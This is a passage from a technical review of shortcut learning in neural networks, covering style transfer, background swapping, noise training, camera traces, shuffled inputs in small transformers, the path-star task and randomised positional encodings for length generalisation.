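Geirhos and colleagues also found that networks trained on repainted images coped better with noise, changes of contrast and many other distortions. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, adding Stylized-ImageNet to the training data reduced the error score from 76.7 to 69.3. They attributed the improvement to the networks' use of shape, since noise or rain disturbs texture more than outline.

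But repainting makes the training set more varied as well as making texture uninformative. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated these effects. Using 20 ImageNet classes, they trained versions of ResNet18, a smaller network, on edge maps, on edge maps repainted with artistic styles, and on various mixtures. Edge maps contain outlines but no texture. All the networks except the baseline also had a second stage of training on ordinary photographs, and all reached about 87% accuracy on clean photographs.

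| Images used besides ordinary photographs | Shape answers (of 100) | Texture answers (of 100) | Mean accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7% |
| Repainted photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0% |
| Repainted edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 5 | 71.6% |
| Repainted edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0% |

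Training on edge maps gave networks a stronger preference for shape than training on repainted photographs did, but it did not make them more robust. The most robust network gave few shape answers, and across the six networks the correlation between shape answers and accuracy on corrupted images is about −0.04. Every network trained with style transfer was more accurate on corrupted images than both networks trained without it. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that robustness comes from the variety of styles and that the shape bias is a by-product.

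Six networks are too few to rule out a modest contribution from shape, and corrupted photographs are only one kind of out-of-distribution test. Still, the result shows that improved accuracy on altered images is not enough to conclude that a perturbation worked by blocking the shortcut it targeted.

A network may need to learn very little to change its behaviour. In a further experiment, Mummadi and colleagues took the network trained on ordinary photographs and kept its filters fixed, adjusting only the scaling and shifting parameters in its normalisation layers, which keep activations in a suitable range. Adjusting these parameters on blurred images raised accuracy on blurred images from 43.0% to 77.3%. Adjusting them on repainted photographs raised the number of cue-conflict images classified by shape from 63 to 130 out of 400. The network had therefore already learned features that represent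 shape, but they had little influence on its classifications.

### Swapping the background

Swapping the background can leave the object intact, which makes the effects easier to interpret than those of style transfer. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) grouped ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle. They cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from photographs of the same class, a random class or the next class in a fixed order. They also made images of the objects on black and of the backgrounds alone.

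Networks trained only on backgrounds classified ordinary photographs with 40–50% accuracy, where guessing would give 11%. For about 35% of the photographs, the standard network needed the background to give the correct class. For 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made it give the background's class.

They then trained a ResNet-50 on each version of the data and tested it on the others. The table gives the accuracy in per cent.

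| Trained on | Ordinary photographs | Same-class backgrounds | Random backgrounds | Next-class backgrounds | Backgrounds alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 40.5 |
| Same-class backgrounds | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 41.6 |
| Random backgrounds | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 14.6 |
| Next-class backgrounds | 52.3 | 48.5 | 53.3 | 78.1 | 8.2 |
| Objects on black | 54.6 | 47.6 | 35.9 | 33.0 | 22.6 |

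Training on random backgrounds worked as intended. Accuracy on random backgrounds rose by about 18 points compared with ordinary training, and it hardly varied with the kind of background. The network also got little from backgrounds alone. (The paper's text gives the gain as 17.3 points, but its table gives 17.95.)

This lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 12.7 points. Training on same-class backgrounds, which remain informative, lowered it by 10.9 points. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from cutting and pasting the objects, or from losing the particular scene around each one, rather than from removing the background cue.

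The last two rows of the table show perturbations that failed. Placing each object on the next class's background replaced the usual association with a new one, since the background still determined the label. The network learned the new association and did well only when it held. On backgrounds alone it scored below chance, as expected of a network that associates each background with a class other than its original one.

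Deleting the background kept the network from relying on it, but the network also never learned to ignore it. When trained on objects against black, it scored 35.9% on random backgrounds, well below the 53.6% from ordinary training. Randomising the background instead trained the network to separate an object from irrelevant surroundings.

More accurate networks tended to lose less accuracy when the background changed, even though they were better at classifying backgrounds alone. Networks trained on all of ImageNet lost 6–14 points when a random background replaced a same-class one, while networks trained only on the nine broad classes lost 13–22. Xiao and colleagues found that neither larger training sets nor finer classes explained much of the difference.

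### Artefacts of the distortion

An altered image may be hard to classify because it lacks a cue or because the alteration left traces, and experiments that use distortions to measure a bias can confuse the two. In the first row of the background table, accuracy is 32.4 points lower on images with random backgrounds than on ordinary photographs. It is 12.2 points lower even when the new background comes from an image of the same class. Rough edges around the pasted object and remnants of the old background may account for some of that 12.2-point drop. Xiao and colleagues therefore measured reliance on the background as the 20.2-point difference between the two altered sets, which had gone through the same processing.

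Removing an object can also leave a clue. The network trained on objects against black backgrounds scored about 23% on backgrounds alone, although it had never seen an informative background. The researchers think it used the size of the region where the object had been, because size is correlated with class.

*Inference Dynamics* (2026) adds a second check to this design. It compares images that show the same object at the same place and scale, first on a same-class background and then on a random one. It then repeats the comparison with the background neutralised instead of replaced. If both versions give the same result, a peculiarity of one replacement background is unlikely to explain it. The two versions may still share a flaw, such as a badly cut outline.

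Geirhos and colleagues note that many of their cue-conflict images, which were made by style transfer, were hard for both people and networks to recognise. Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither the shape nor the texture, so it measures a network's preference only on images where the network recognised one of the two.

### From one kind of noise to another

Training a network on one distortion can make it very good at classifying images with that distortion but no better with others. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained ResNet-50 networks from scratch on distorted photographs from 16 everyday categories. The networks consistently outperformed people on the exact distortions they had trained on. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, performed at chance (6.25%)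 on uniform noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel. Training on uniform noise did not make networks robust to salt-and-pepper noise either, although the two look much alike to people.

A likely reason is that a network has to handle each kind of noise differently. Salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black or white and leaves the others intact, so a network can discard extreme values and use the rest. Uniform noise changes every pixel, so discarding extreme values helps little and the network has to average neighbouring pixels instead. Bishop's penalty would be the same for both at equal variance, but these distortions were too large for it to apply.

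Another explanation concerns spatial frequency. Gradual changes in brightness across an image are low frequencies, and fine detail is high frequencies. Mummadi and colleagues cite a Fourier analysis by Yin and colleagues (2019), which showed that networks rely on high-frequency components. Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has about equal power at all frequencies, whereas photographs have most of their power at low ones, so the noise mainly obscures fine detail. Training with it should make a network rely more on coarser features. This would help with blur and other damage to fine detail, but not with fog or low contrast, which alter the coarse features.

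Results from Stylized-ImageNet give this account some support. The painting styles add a lot of fine detail and sharp edges, and the network trained on these images handled only blur worse than the standard network did. But frequency cannot fully explain the failure to generalise between salt-and-pepper and uniform noise, since both spread their power about evenly across frequencies.

Training on some distortions can improve robustness to others. Mummadi and colleagues list Rusak and colleagues' (2020) method of training with noise among the successful ways to make networks more robust to corruptions in general. Training on both ordinary and repainted photographs improved results on 13 of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, none of which appeared in training. A network can learn a remedy specific to a single fixed distortion, but such remedies are less useful when the distortions vary widely.

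### When an image has several shortcuts

Li and colleagues (2023) found that reducing a model's reliance on one shortcut increased its reliance on others, which they call a "Whac-A-Mole" dilemma.

Blocking one shortcut can leave a classifier more vulnerable to another, as an extension of the two-feature example shows. If a second shortcut, B, equals the label plus independent noise of variance 0.5, the best weights are 1 for the core feature, 4 for the original shortcut, A, and 2 for B. Randomising A in training reduces its weight to zero and leaves the other two unchanged.

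| Training data | Test as in training | A reversed | B reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 99.6% | 35.3% | 87.2% |
| A randomised | 95.8% | 95.8% | 28.2% |
| A and B randomised | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

In the first row, A and the core feature together outweigh B when B is misleading. Once A is gone, B outweighs the core feature. The classifier has lost the cue that corrected B's errors, though it has not learned to use B more strongly. The perturbation would look completely successful in a test that reverses only A.

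In a real network the weight on B may also grow, because training keeps adjusting the features to reduce the remaining error. The remedy here is to randomise both shortcuts, which requires knowing about both. Li and colleagues identified a shortcut that would be easy to overlook. In LAION, a very large collection of captioned web images, pictures of cardboard boxes often carry watermarks.

### Camera traces in current vision models

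*Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, 2026) studies the kind of cue that Doersch and colleagues found, but in encoders trained on large labelled or captioned image collections. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers for use in other tasks. The cue consists of faint traces left by the camera and by later processing, such as JPEG compression, resizing or sharpening. These traces can predict content because people photograph different things in different ways. In LAION, for instance, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken with longer lenses than pictures of plots of land.

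To test whether such correlations cause the reliance, the researchers recompressed ImageNet with 22 combinations of JPEG settings. They assigned one combination to each class and varied the share of images that received their class's combination rather than a random one. As this share rose, the networks encoded more information about compression. Their accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images with the same link between class and compression. The networks also became better at identifying resizing and camera make, although neither had been tied to the classes, so they had apparently learned to attend to fine pixel traces in general.

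Stojnić and colleagues then trained ResNet-50 on the original ImageNet with added colour jitter, greyscale conversion and blur. To measure interference, they classified each test image by its nearest neighbours among the training images. They calculated the gap between accuracy when the training images of the right class had the same processing as the test image and accuracy when those of the wrong classes did. With the added perturbations, this gap fell from 2.7 to 1.4 points for compression and from 4.2 to 1.8 for resizing. A similar gap for camera type fell from 3.5 to 1.6. Ordinary accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 77.3%, and accuracy on ImageNet sketches rose from 26.4% to 30.0%.

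Some traces remained, as a linear probe could still identify which of six compression levels an image had 30.7% of the time, down from 37.3%, where chance is about 17%. After training the network, the researchers also added a linear layer trained to make the compression level hard to predict. Combining this layer with the perturbations reduced the probe's accuracy to 24.7% and the compression gap to 0.3 points, with ordinary accuracy at 76.5%. The gap for camera type stayed at 1.6 points.

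Replacing photographs with generated images did not solve the problem either. Networks trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, encoded about as much information about how images had been processed as networks trained on ImageNet, even though all the pictures had the same compression settings. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that the generator reproduces the processing traces in its training data.

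In these experiments, reducing sensitivity to one trace usually reduced sensitivity to the others. The researchers note that this contradicts Li and colleagues' finding. The two results may be compatible if the outcome depends on how closely the shortcuts are related. Compression and resizing both alter fine pixel detail, so blur weakens both. A watermark and a background have less in common, and a perturbation aimed at one can leave the other intact.

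## Experiments on small transformers: shuffling the order of the input

Shuffling a list changes only the positions of its items, so it leaves none of the traces that cutting and pasting leave in a photograph. In experiments with small transformers, shuffling reliably stops the network from depending on order, but the network often still does not learn the structural solution.

Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, trained a 12-layer GPT-2, a small language model design from 2019, from scratch on problems such as "a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b; what is c?". Each step after the first combines the previous step's variable with a new number by addition or subtraction. The arithmetic is modulo 23, so results wrap round after 22 and every number fits in one token. The model had to answer without writing out intermediate results,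 which is called implicit reasoning.

The researchers generated 25,000 problem templates for each length from two to five steps and filled in random letters for the variables. With only one set of letters per template, the model struggled with the same templates when the letters changed. Two sets per template were enough to fix this. The researchers also excluded test problems whose earlier calculations matched those of a training problem beyond the first step, so that the model could not just recall an intermediate result.

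### Premises in a fixed order

When the equations always appeared in the order of calculation, the model correctly answered every problem of up to five steps. It got 99% right with one extra step and nearly 90% with two.

Activation patching showed that the model worked through the steps one at a time. When the researchers patched in activations from a problem with a different first number, the patches that changed the output were at the end of each step, and in deeper layers for later steps. In a control, the researchers changed the numbers in the first two steps but kept the second result the same, for example by replacing 4 + 6 followed by + 5 with 4 + 1 followed by + 10. The effect of patching then faded after the second step, as expected if later steps use only that result.

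Another experiment limited how far back each token could attend. Each step takes six tokens. With a six-token window, the model could not solve the problems at all, but accuracy recovered quickly once the window reached into the previous step.

Lin and colleagues nevertheless call this solution a shortcut. In a fixed order, the variable in each equation comes from the equation just before it, so the model can ignore the variable's name. The model does the arithmetic correctly but links the equations by what this report calls positional binding. If "c = 4 + b" came before "b = a − 3", using the previous result would give the wrong value.

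### Shuffled premises and number chaining

The researchers then trained models on the same problems with the equations shuffled, using up to five orders per template. On randomly ordered test problems, accuracy was 100% for two steps, 83% for three, 53% for four and 37% for five. Accuracy was similar when the test equations were in forward order (43% for five steps) or reverse order (38%). Shuffling therefore removed the models' dependence on order, as intended, but they still had not learned to follow the variables.

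Lin and colleagues attribute the errors to a shortcut they describe as chaining numbers. In the example above, a is 8, b is 5 and c is 9. One can find c without working out a or b by adding all the numbers with their signs: 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. The order of the equations doesn't affect this sum, so shuffling them cannot block the shortcut.

Now change the second equation to b = 3 − a. The right answer is b = −5, which is 18 modulo 23, and c = 22. Adding the numbers with their written signs gives 15, and treating the minus sign as if it belonged to the 3 gives 9. The correct sum is −6 − 2 + 3 + 4. Subtracting a variable flips the sign of every number that went into that variable, and leaves the others alone. In general, the answer is

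Σᵢ (−1)^kᵢ sᵢnᵢ,

where nᵢ is a number in the problem, sᵢ is its written sign, and kᵢ counts the later steps that subtract a variable. If no step does, every kᵢ is zero and chaining is exact. Otherwise the model has to know which steps come later in the calculation, and in a shuffled list only the variable names show that.

Accuracy fell sharply when steps subtracted a variable. On five-step problems with no such step, it was 90–92%. With one, it fell to 20% in forward order, 10% in reverse and 9% in random order. With two, it was 3–4%, which is what guessing among 23 answers would give. The accuracy of the model trained on ordered equations varied only slightly in this way, even on seven-step problems.

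The generator made a quarter of the later steps subtract a variable, so about 32% of five-step problems contain no such step (0.75⁴). The average of the random-order accuracies, weighted by how common each kind of problem is, is about 33%, close to the measured 37%. Most of the model's correct answers on five-step problems therefore come from the problems that chaining can solve.

Lin and colleagues also looked for chaining in the activations. The models trained from scratch were too inaccurate to analyse, so they used a 24-layer GPT-2 pretrained on ordinary text and analysed its activations only on short problems. For equations of the forms "number + variable", "variable + number" and "variable − number", patching affected the output only at the number tokens and the answer position. For "number − variable", patching at the variable also had an effect. These results held for every order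 of the equations. They fit the account of chaining well, but they come from a different, more accurate model. For the models trained from scratch, the evidence for chaining is mainly the pattern of errors.

The same pattern appeared in four models released in 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Lin and colleagues gave them three-step problems with intermediate results between 0 and 22, so that the modulus never mattered, and told them to answer directly. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% with no subtracted variables to about 30% with two, whatever the order of the equations. It did better on nine-step problems without subtracted variables than on three-step problems with two. Rewriting the equations as sentences about apples gave similar results. In forward order, GPT-4o scored 94%, 47% and 28% on problems with zero, one and two subtracted variables.

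These results show that subtracted variables are hard for such models, but chaining is only one possible reason. The form "6 − c" may be rarer in their training data than "c − 6", and the researchers could not inspect the closed models. The test also excluded written reasoning, which current models normally use on such problems.

### Depth, data or the ban on written steps

Lin and colleagues varied some of the factors that could make shuffled problems hard. Doubling the number of layers to 24 did not help a model trained from scratch. Including more orders per template did not help either, and when they included every possible order, the model soon overfitted. Starting from a pretrained model and adding templates helped considerably. The table gives accuracy on five-step problems in random order, by the number of steps that subtract a variable.

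| Model and training data | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, from scratch | 90% | 9% | 3% | 2% | 2% |
| 24 layers, pretrained GPT-2 | 100% | 90% | 83% | 35% | 8% |
| The same, 50,000 templates per length | 100% | 97% | 92% | 70% | 26% |
| The same, 500,000 five-step templates | 100% | 100% | 95% | 81% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, pretrained | 100% | 89% | 81% | 74% | 61% |

Lin and colleagues conclude that more data does not fix the underlying flaw. That seems too strong, because accuracy rises in every difficult column as templates are added. Problems with four subtracted variables are also rare (one in 256 five-step problems, or about 100 of the original 25,000 templates), so a model can do well overall without solving them. But a model that had fully learned the structural solution would do about equally well in every column, and none of these models does.

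The table also suggests that generating problems that subtract variables more often would discourage chaining better than shuffling does. Chaining often works because three quarters of the later steps do not subtract a variable. More of these subtractions would make it fail on more of the training problems, whereas reordering the same equations leaves its score unchanged.

The ban on written steps also matters. In Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a similar model, a 12-layer GPT-2 with rotary position encoding, on arithmetic word problems modulo 23. They shuffled each problem's sentences, but their training examples included written solutions that calculated the quantities in a workable order. The model solved nearly all new problems of the kind it was trained on, and did well on problems that needed more operations than any in training. So shuffling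 alone does not prevent a small transformer from learning to follow the variables.

A written solution gives the model an error signal at every step. To write the next line, the model only has to find an equation whose inputs it has already calculated and do one operation. The solution also restores the order of the calculation, which the problem statement scrambled. The two studies used different problems and different amounts of data, so the comparison is not controlled, but the difference in outcome is large.

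### Implicit deduction from shuffled rules

A model can also learn from written steps and still answer without them. In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) gave transformers a set of facts, a set of rules such as "if A and B, then C", and a statement to prove or reject. They always shuffled the facts, the rules and the premises within each rule. They measured difficulty by logical depth, the number of rounds of applying rules needed to reach the statement or run out of new conclusions. Training covered depths up to 6.

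*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* found that simple statistics can reveal the answers to logic problems. Shuffling does not remove these statistics. In the original data, the number of times the statement appeared in the problem had a correlation of 0.43 with whether it was provable. To weaken such cues, Vompa and Tammet removed or added a few rules or facts to create nearly identical problems with the opposite answer. Adding these problems to the data reduced the correlation to 0.08.

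They made two other changes. First, they let every token in the problem attend to every other, including later ones. In an ordinary language model, a token can only attend to earlier tokens, so if a rule comes before the facts it needs, the model cannot use those facts at the rule's position. Second, they trained the same weights on both a direct answer and a written proof, arranged so that tokens in one could not attend to tokens in the other.

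The researchers trained eight-layer models with every combination of these changes and tested them on problems from a different generator. On problems of the same size and depth as those in training, joint training raised the accuracy of direct answers by 18.9 points on average (± 8.4), and attention in both directions raised it by 8.4 (± 7.1). Adding the near-identical problems raised it by 7.1 points (± 3.0) in models that also learned from written proofs, but made no clear difference in the others (−0.6 ± 7.8).

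Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that relies entirely on shortcuts may have nothing left to learn from once they are removed. Their averages are inconclusive about whether removing shortcuts hurts performance on problems of the size used in training. On the largest and deepest problems, removing them improved performance by 7.8 points, even without written proofs.

With all three changes, increasing the number of layers from 8 to 128 made direct answers as good as written proofs on problems up to the trained depth. Written proofs remained better on deeper problems. Adding layers therefore helped here, although doubling them had not helped Lin and colleagues' model. A likely reason is that extra layers allow more steps of deduction but do not specify what those steps should be, whereas the written proofs did. The tasks also differ in that a yes-or-no answer is easier to guess than one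 of 23 numbers.

### The path-star task

Some shortcuts survive shuffling because they never used order in the first place. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a task that isolates one of them. A path-star graph consists of several arms leading out from one starting node. The model receives the edges in random order, the start and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path between them. In this small instance, the start is 5 and the goal is 2:

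```
      8 → 1 → 6
    ↗
  5
    ↘
      3 → 9 → 2
```

The edges might appear in the order 9→2, 5→8, 1→6, 3→9, 8→1, 5→3, and the answer is the path 5, 3, 9, 2. The only difficult decision is whether to go from 5 to 8 or 3. Searching backward from the goal settles it, as in the five-edge graph.

Language models usually learn by predicting each token of the correct answer from the correct tokens before it, which is called teacher forcing. When the model has to predict 9, it already has the correct 3, so it can find the edge that begins with 3 and output the node at the other end. The same lookup gives 2 after 9. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

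Random edge order doesn't affect the cheat, because the lookup matches node names wherever the edge appears. Renaming the nodes doesn't affect it either. The cheat is a case of symbolic binding, and each lookup is a correct step along the arm. But it doesn't use the goal, and it removes almost all of the error from which the model could have learned to search. Only the first node after the start still provides a useful training signal.

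That signal is hard to learn from because the backward search ends at an unrelated node if any one lookup is wrong, even if the rest are right. In the small graph, the search takes two lookups to get from 2 to 3, and longer arms take more. With ten candidate operations for each of four lookups, only one combination in 10,000 would give the right node. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under assumptions of this kind, that the time needed to find the right combination grows exponentially with the number of lookups.

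A small transformer trained from scratch, a large pretrained GPT-2, and Mamba, which has a different architecture, each fitted 200,000 training graphs perfectly. All three still failed in-distribution, finding the right path in new graphs of exactly the same shape about as often as choosing an arm at random would.

To check for the cheat, Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the trained models a randomly chosen neighbour of the start as the first step. In nearly every setting, the models then followed that arm to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. When asked for the path in reverse, from goal to start, even models trained from scratch learned the task, because each node can be found from the previous one with a single lookup and no step requires a difficult decision.

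They also tried replacing the correct tokens fed to the model with copies of one meaningless token, which makes the shortcut impossible. On most graphs, the models then failed to fit even the training data. On some easier graphs, the models learned the task, starting with the nodes nearest the goal, as one would expect if they were learning to search backward.

### A shuffle that keeps each arm in order

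In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) separated the effect of the cheat from the effect of edge order. He trained small eight-layer transformers, generated new graphs throughout training, and ran most experiments five times with different random seeds. A run counted as a success if the model wrote more than 95% of paths correctly.

No run succeeded with a full shuffle of the edges at any size he tried, even when the whole graph had only nine nodes. He then used a shuffle that mixes the arms together but keeps the edges of each arm in order, such as 5→8, 5→3, 3→9, 8→1, 9→2, 1→6. The table compares the two shuffles. Its last row combines a full shuffle with a change to the tokens fed to the model, which replaces some of the correct path nodes with a blank token or a random node.

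| Share of runs that succeeded | 2 arms of 5 nodes | 5 of 5 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 9 | 3 of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full shuffle | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | – |
| Order kept within each arm | 100% | 60% | 100% | 60% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Full shuffle, some path nodes replaced | 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 60% | 80% |

The length of an arm here includes the starting node. Keeping the order helps because the model attends only to earlier tokens. If 5→3 always comes before 3→9, the model can learn one rule for passing information along the arm. After a full shuffle, either edge may come first, so the model has to learn a separate rule for each case.

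Keeping some order can also create a new shortcut. If each arm stays in one block and only the blocks change places, the correct first node is always the same distance before the goal, and the model can copy it from that position, so Frydenlund avoided this arrangement. His mixed shuffle leaves a weaker cue, since an arm that starts early in the list also tends to end early. With two arms of five nodes, guessing from this cue would be right about 66% of the time, well short of the 95% that counted as success.

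The networks that learned the task apparently kept using the cheat. Their accuracy on the later nodes stayed the same when they learned to choose the first one, and a change of method would probably have disturbed it. The cheat does no harm once the first node is right, because following the edges forward from there leads to the goal. Blocking it is therefore unnecessary if the model can get enough signal for the backward search from another source.

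### When the order is part of the problem

In some tasks the order of the input determines the answer, so a generator can't shuffle it within an example. For example, sorting a word's letters and then moving each one forward in the alphabet, with z becoming a, can give a different result from moving them first and then sorting. The generator can still vary the order of the operations from one example to the next.

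In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply chains of up to six operations to short strings of letters, then tested them on chains that were not in the training data. Some models wrote out the result of every operation, and others gave only the final string.

To measure how unevenly the operations were spread, they compared the operations found at each place in training and test. For chains of length k, the measure is

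D = (1/k) Σⱼ KL(Pⱼ test ‖ Pⱼ training),

where Pⱼ is the distribution of operations at place j and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are the same and grows as they move apart. If sorting nearly always comes first in training but last in the test, D is large. Accuracy fell steadily as D rose, both for models that wrote out their steps and for those that did not. On one set of operations, the step-by-step models were more sensitive when their position encoding marked absolute places than when it marked distances between tokens. Writing out the steps thus does not remove positional shortcuts if each operation keeps to its usual place.

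Pruthi and colleagues also found a reason to doubt some good results on new chains. Two different chains can compute the same function, for instance when one contains an operation that does nothing, so a model can answer correctly on a "new" chain because it has already learned that function as a whole. When they used random one-to-one substitutions of letters, so that no two chains were equivalent, the models that gave only final answers scored 0% on new chains of every length from two to six. The step-by-step models scored almost perfectly when chain lengths matched those in training.

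With ordinary string operations, answer-only models scored 4% when no test chain had an equivalent in training and 70% when all did. (The 4% comes from the paper's table; its text gives 1%.) Varying the order of operations can produce high test scores without teaching a model to combine operations, if some of the reordered chains are equivalent.

### Order as a shortcut and as a scaffold

In these experiments, a consistent order can act as a shortcut, but it can also make the solution easier to learn. Lin and colleagues' ordered equations let a model do correct arithmetic without reading variable names. In Frydenlund's work, ordering the arms let a model learn a search that it otherwise could not. If order helps mainly by breaking the task into smaller pieces, other ways of providing those pieces should work even when the input is fully shuffled.

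Frydenlund's remaining experiments support this. In one, he asked for an arm by naming any node on it instead of always the last. Some of these nodes are only a step or two from the start, so the training data included short searches as well as long ones. In others, he trained on arms of different lengths, or on arms with side branches that require further choices. All three changes made small graphs learnable under a full shuffle, but none removed the cheat. Such variety may also explain why the models in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* learned from shuffled edge lists, since their training graphs varied in shape and path length.

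Writing out intermediate steps helps only if they are parts of the search itself. Frydenlund also had models write down the first and last node of every arm before giving the path, and only 4 of 80 runs succeeded. Matching the two ends of an arm requires the whole search, so writing them down first did not make any part of it easier.

But ordering the arms also helps in another way. When Frydenlund combined ordered arms with replaced path nodes, 60% of runs succeeded on graphs with five arms of nine nodes, whereas the same node replacement under a full shuffle never worked at that size. If both changes only broke the task into pieces, one might expect adding the second to help less. He suggests that the replaced nodes supply the smaller searches, while the ordered arms make it easier to pass information along the list.

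These methods make the search learnable, but none worked reliably as the graphs grew. Networks trained on ordered arms were also tested on them, so they had no need to learn how to pass information when a later edge comes first in the list, and they might well fail on fully shuffled input. Replaced nodes, nearer goals and written solutions avoid that risk because the model trains on fully shuffled input from the start.

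## Experiments on length: randomising position numbers and spacing

Shuffling a list changes which item is in each position but adds no new positions. An input longer than any in training does add new positions, and transformers often fail on such inputs, even when the task is as simple as copying a string. Length generalisation is the ability to handle these longer inputs. Researchers have tried to improve it by randomising the position numbers that a model attaches to its tokens, or by inserting random spaces in the text.

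### Why models fail on longer inputs

In a three-digit sum written with one character per token, the first digits of the two numbers are at positions 1 and 5. Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) point out in *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* that the simplest rule is to add the digits at such fixed positions. This rule breaks in a four-digit sum, where position 5 holds the plus sign. The longer sum and its answer also extend to positions that never occurred in training.

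Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, studied both problems in a one-layer transformer that had to copy the token a fixed number of places before the last one. Training inputs had 8 to 16 tokens. One version used a learned absolute encoding, which adds a separate trainable vector for each position number. Its accuracy was 100% on inputs of up to 16 tokens but only about 7% on longer ones, where guessing gives 5%. Training examples never use the vectors for positions beyond 16, so these vectors stay random or, with a penalty on large weights, shrink towards zero. The attention stays fixed on some position inside the training range.

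A version with rotary encoding was still 83% accurate at 48 tokens when the target was one place back. Rotary comparisons depend only on the distance between tokens, so "one place back" means the same at every length. Accuracy fell because attention divides a total weight of 1 among all the tokens, so each extra token leaves less for the others. Singh and colleagues fitted a curve in which the weight on the right token drops from about 0.87 at 16 tokens to about 0.54 at 48.

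Relative distances don't help if the task needs distances that training never included. To reverse a string, a model has to connect the first token of the input with the last token of the output, and the distance between them grows with the string's length.

### Drawing position numbers at random

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, make large position numbers and distances familiar without training on long inputs. Their method works as follows:

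1. Choose a limit L larger than the longest test input. They used 2,048 for tests of up to 500 tokens.
2. At each training step, pick an input length n, here between 1 and 40.
3. Draw n different whole numbers between 1 and L, with every set equally likely.
4. Sort the numbers in ascending order.
5. Give the smallest number to the first token, the next to the second, and so on, then compute the position encoding from these numbers.

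All inputs in a batch share the same numbers, and the next batch gets new ones. The model also receives random numbers at test. For a five-token input, two training steps might look like this:

| Token | c | a | d | b | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Numbers in one step | 36 | 640 | 911 | 1187 | 1702 |
| Numbers in another step | 208 | 215 | 1033 | 1490 | 1988 |

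The token "d" is third in every row, but its position number changes, so a rule tied to one number stops working. The distance from "c" to "a" is 604 in one step and 7 in the other, so a fixed distance doesn't identify the neighbouring token either. The model can still recover the order because later tokens always have larger numbers. Without the sorting step, accuracy fell by 15.7 points on average.

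The test inputs still differ from the training inputs in how closely their position numbers are spaced. The average gap between neighbouring numbers is (L + 1)/(n + 1), which is about 50 for 40 tokens and 4 for 500. Only about 8% of the gaps in a 40-token training input are 4 or less, so the model has never seen an input made up mostly of such small gaps.

### Which tasks improved

Ruoss and colleagues trained small five-layer transformers on 15 tasks with inputs of up to 40 tokens and tested them on lengths 41 to 500. The table compares the best standard option, which could be no position encoding, with the best randomised encoding. Each score is the highest across ten random seeds and three learning rates.

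| Task | Guessing | Best standard | Best randomised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing duplicate | 50% | 56.5% | 100.0% |
| Reverse string | 50% | 62.3% | 95.1% |
| Duplicate string | 50% | 52.8% | 75.1% |
| Stack manipulation | 50% | 57.5% | 77.9% |
| Odds first | 50% | 52.8% | 69.3% |
| Cycle navigation | 20% | 61.9% | 73.6% |
| Binary addition | 50% | 54.3% | 64.5% |
| Bucket sort | 20% | 91.9% | 100.0% |
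| Even pairs | 50% | 96.4% | 100.0% |
| Modular arithmetic (simple) | 20% | 24.2% | 28.1% |
| Modular arithmetic | 20% | 32.5% | 34.9% |
| Solve equation | 20% | 25.7% | 28.1% |
| Square root | 50% | 52.4% | 53.3% |
| Parity check | 50% | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Binary multiplication | 50% | 52.2% | 52.1% |

The average gain is 12.0 points, but it is very uneven: the last six tasks each gained less than four points, if anything. Unfamiliar positions cannot be the only obstacle on those tasks. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) found that on parity, which asks whether a count is odd or even, transformers failed to fit even their training data, so they had no working rule to extend to longer inputs.

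Some of the successes are also partial. Guessing scores 50% even on tasks that output whole strings, so the scores evidently measure accuracy per token, and a model with 75.1% on duplication gets about a quarter of the tokens wrong. Results also varied across seeds. With randomised relative encoding, string reversal averaged 77.1%, compared with 95.1% for the best run.

Training on short inputs with random positions saves computation, because the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input length. On the missing-duplicate task, it reached 90% accuracy about 35 times faster than ordinary training on inputs of up to 500 tokens.

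### Random Float Sampling

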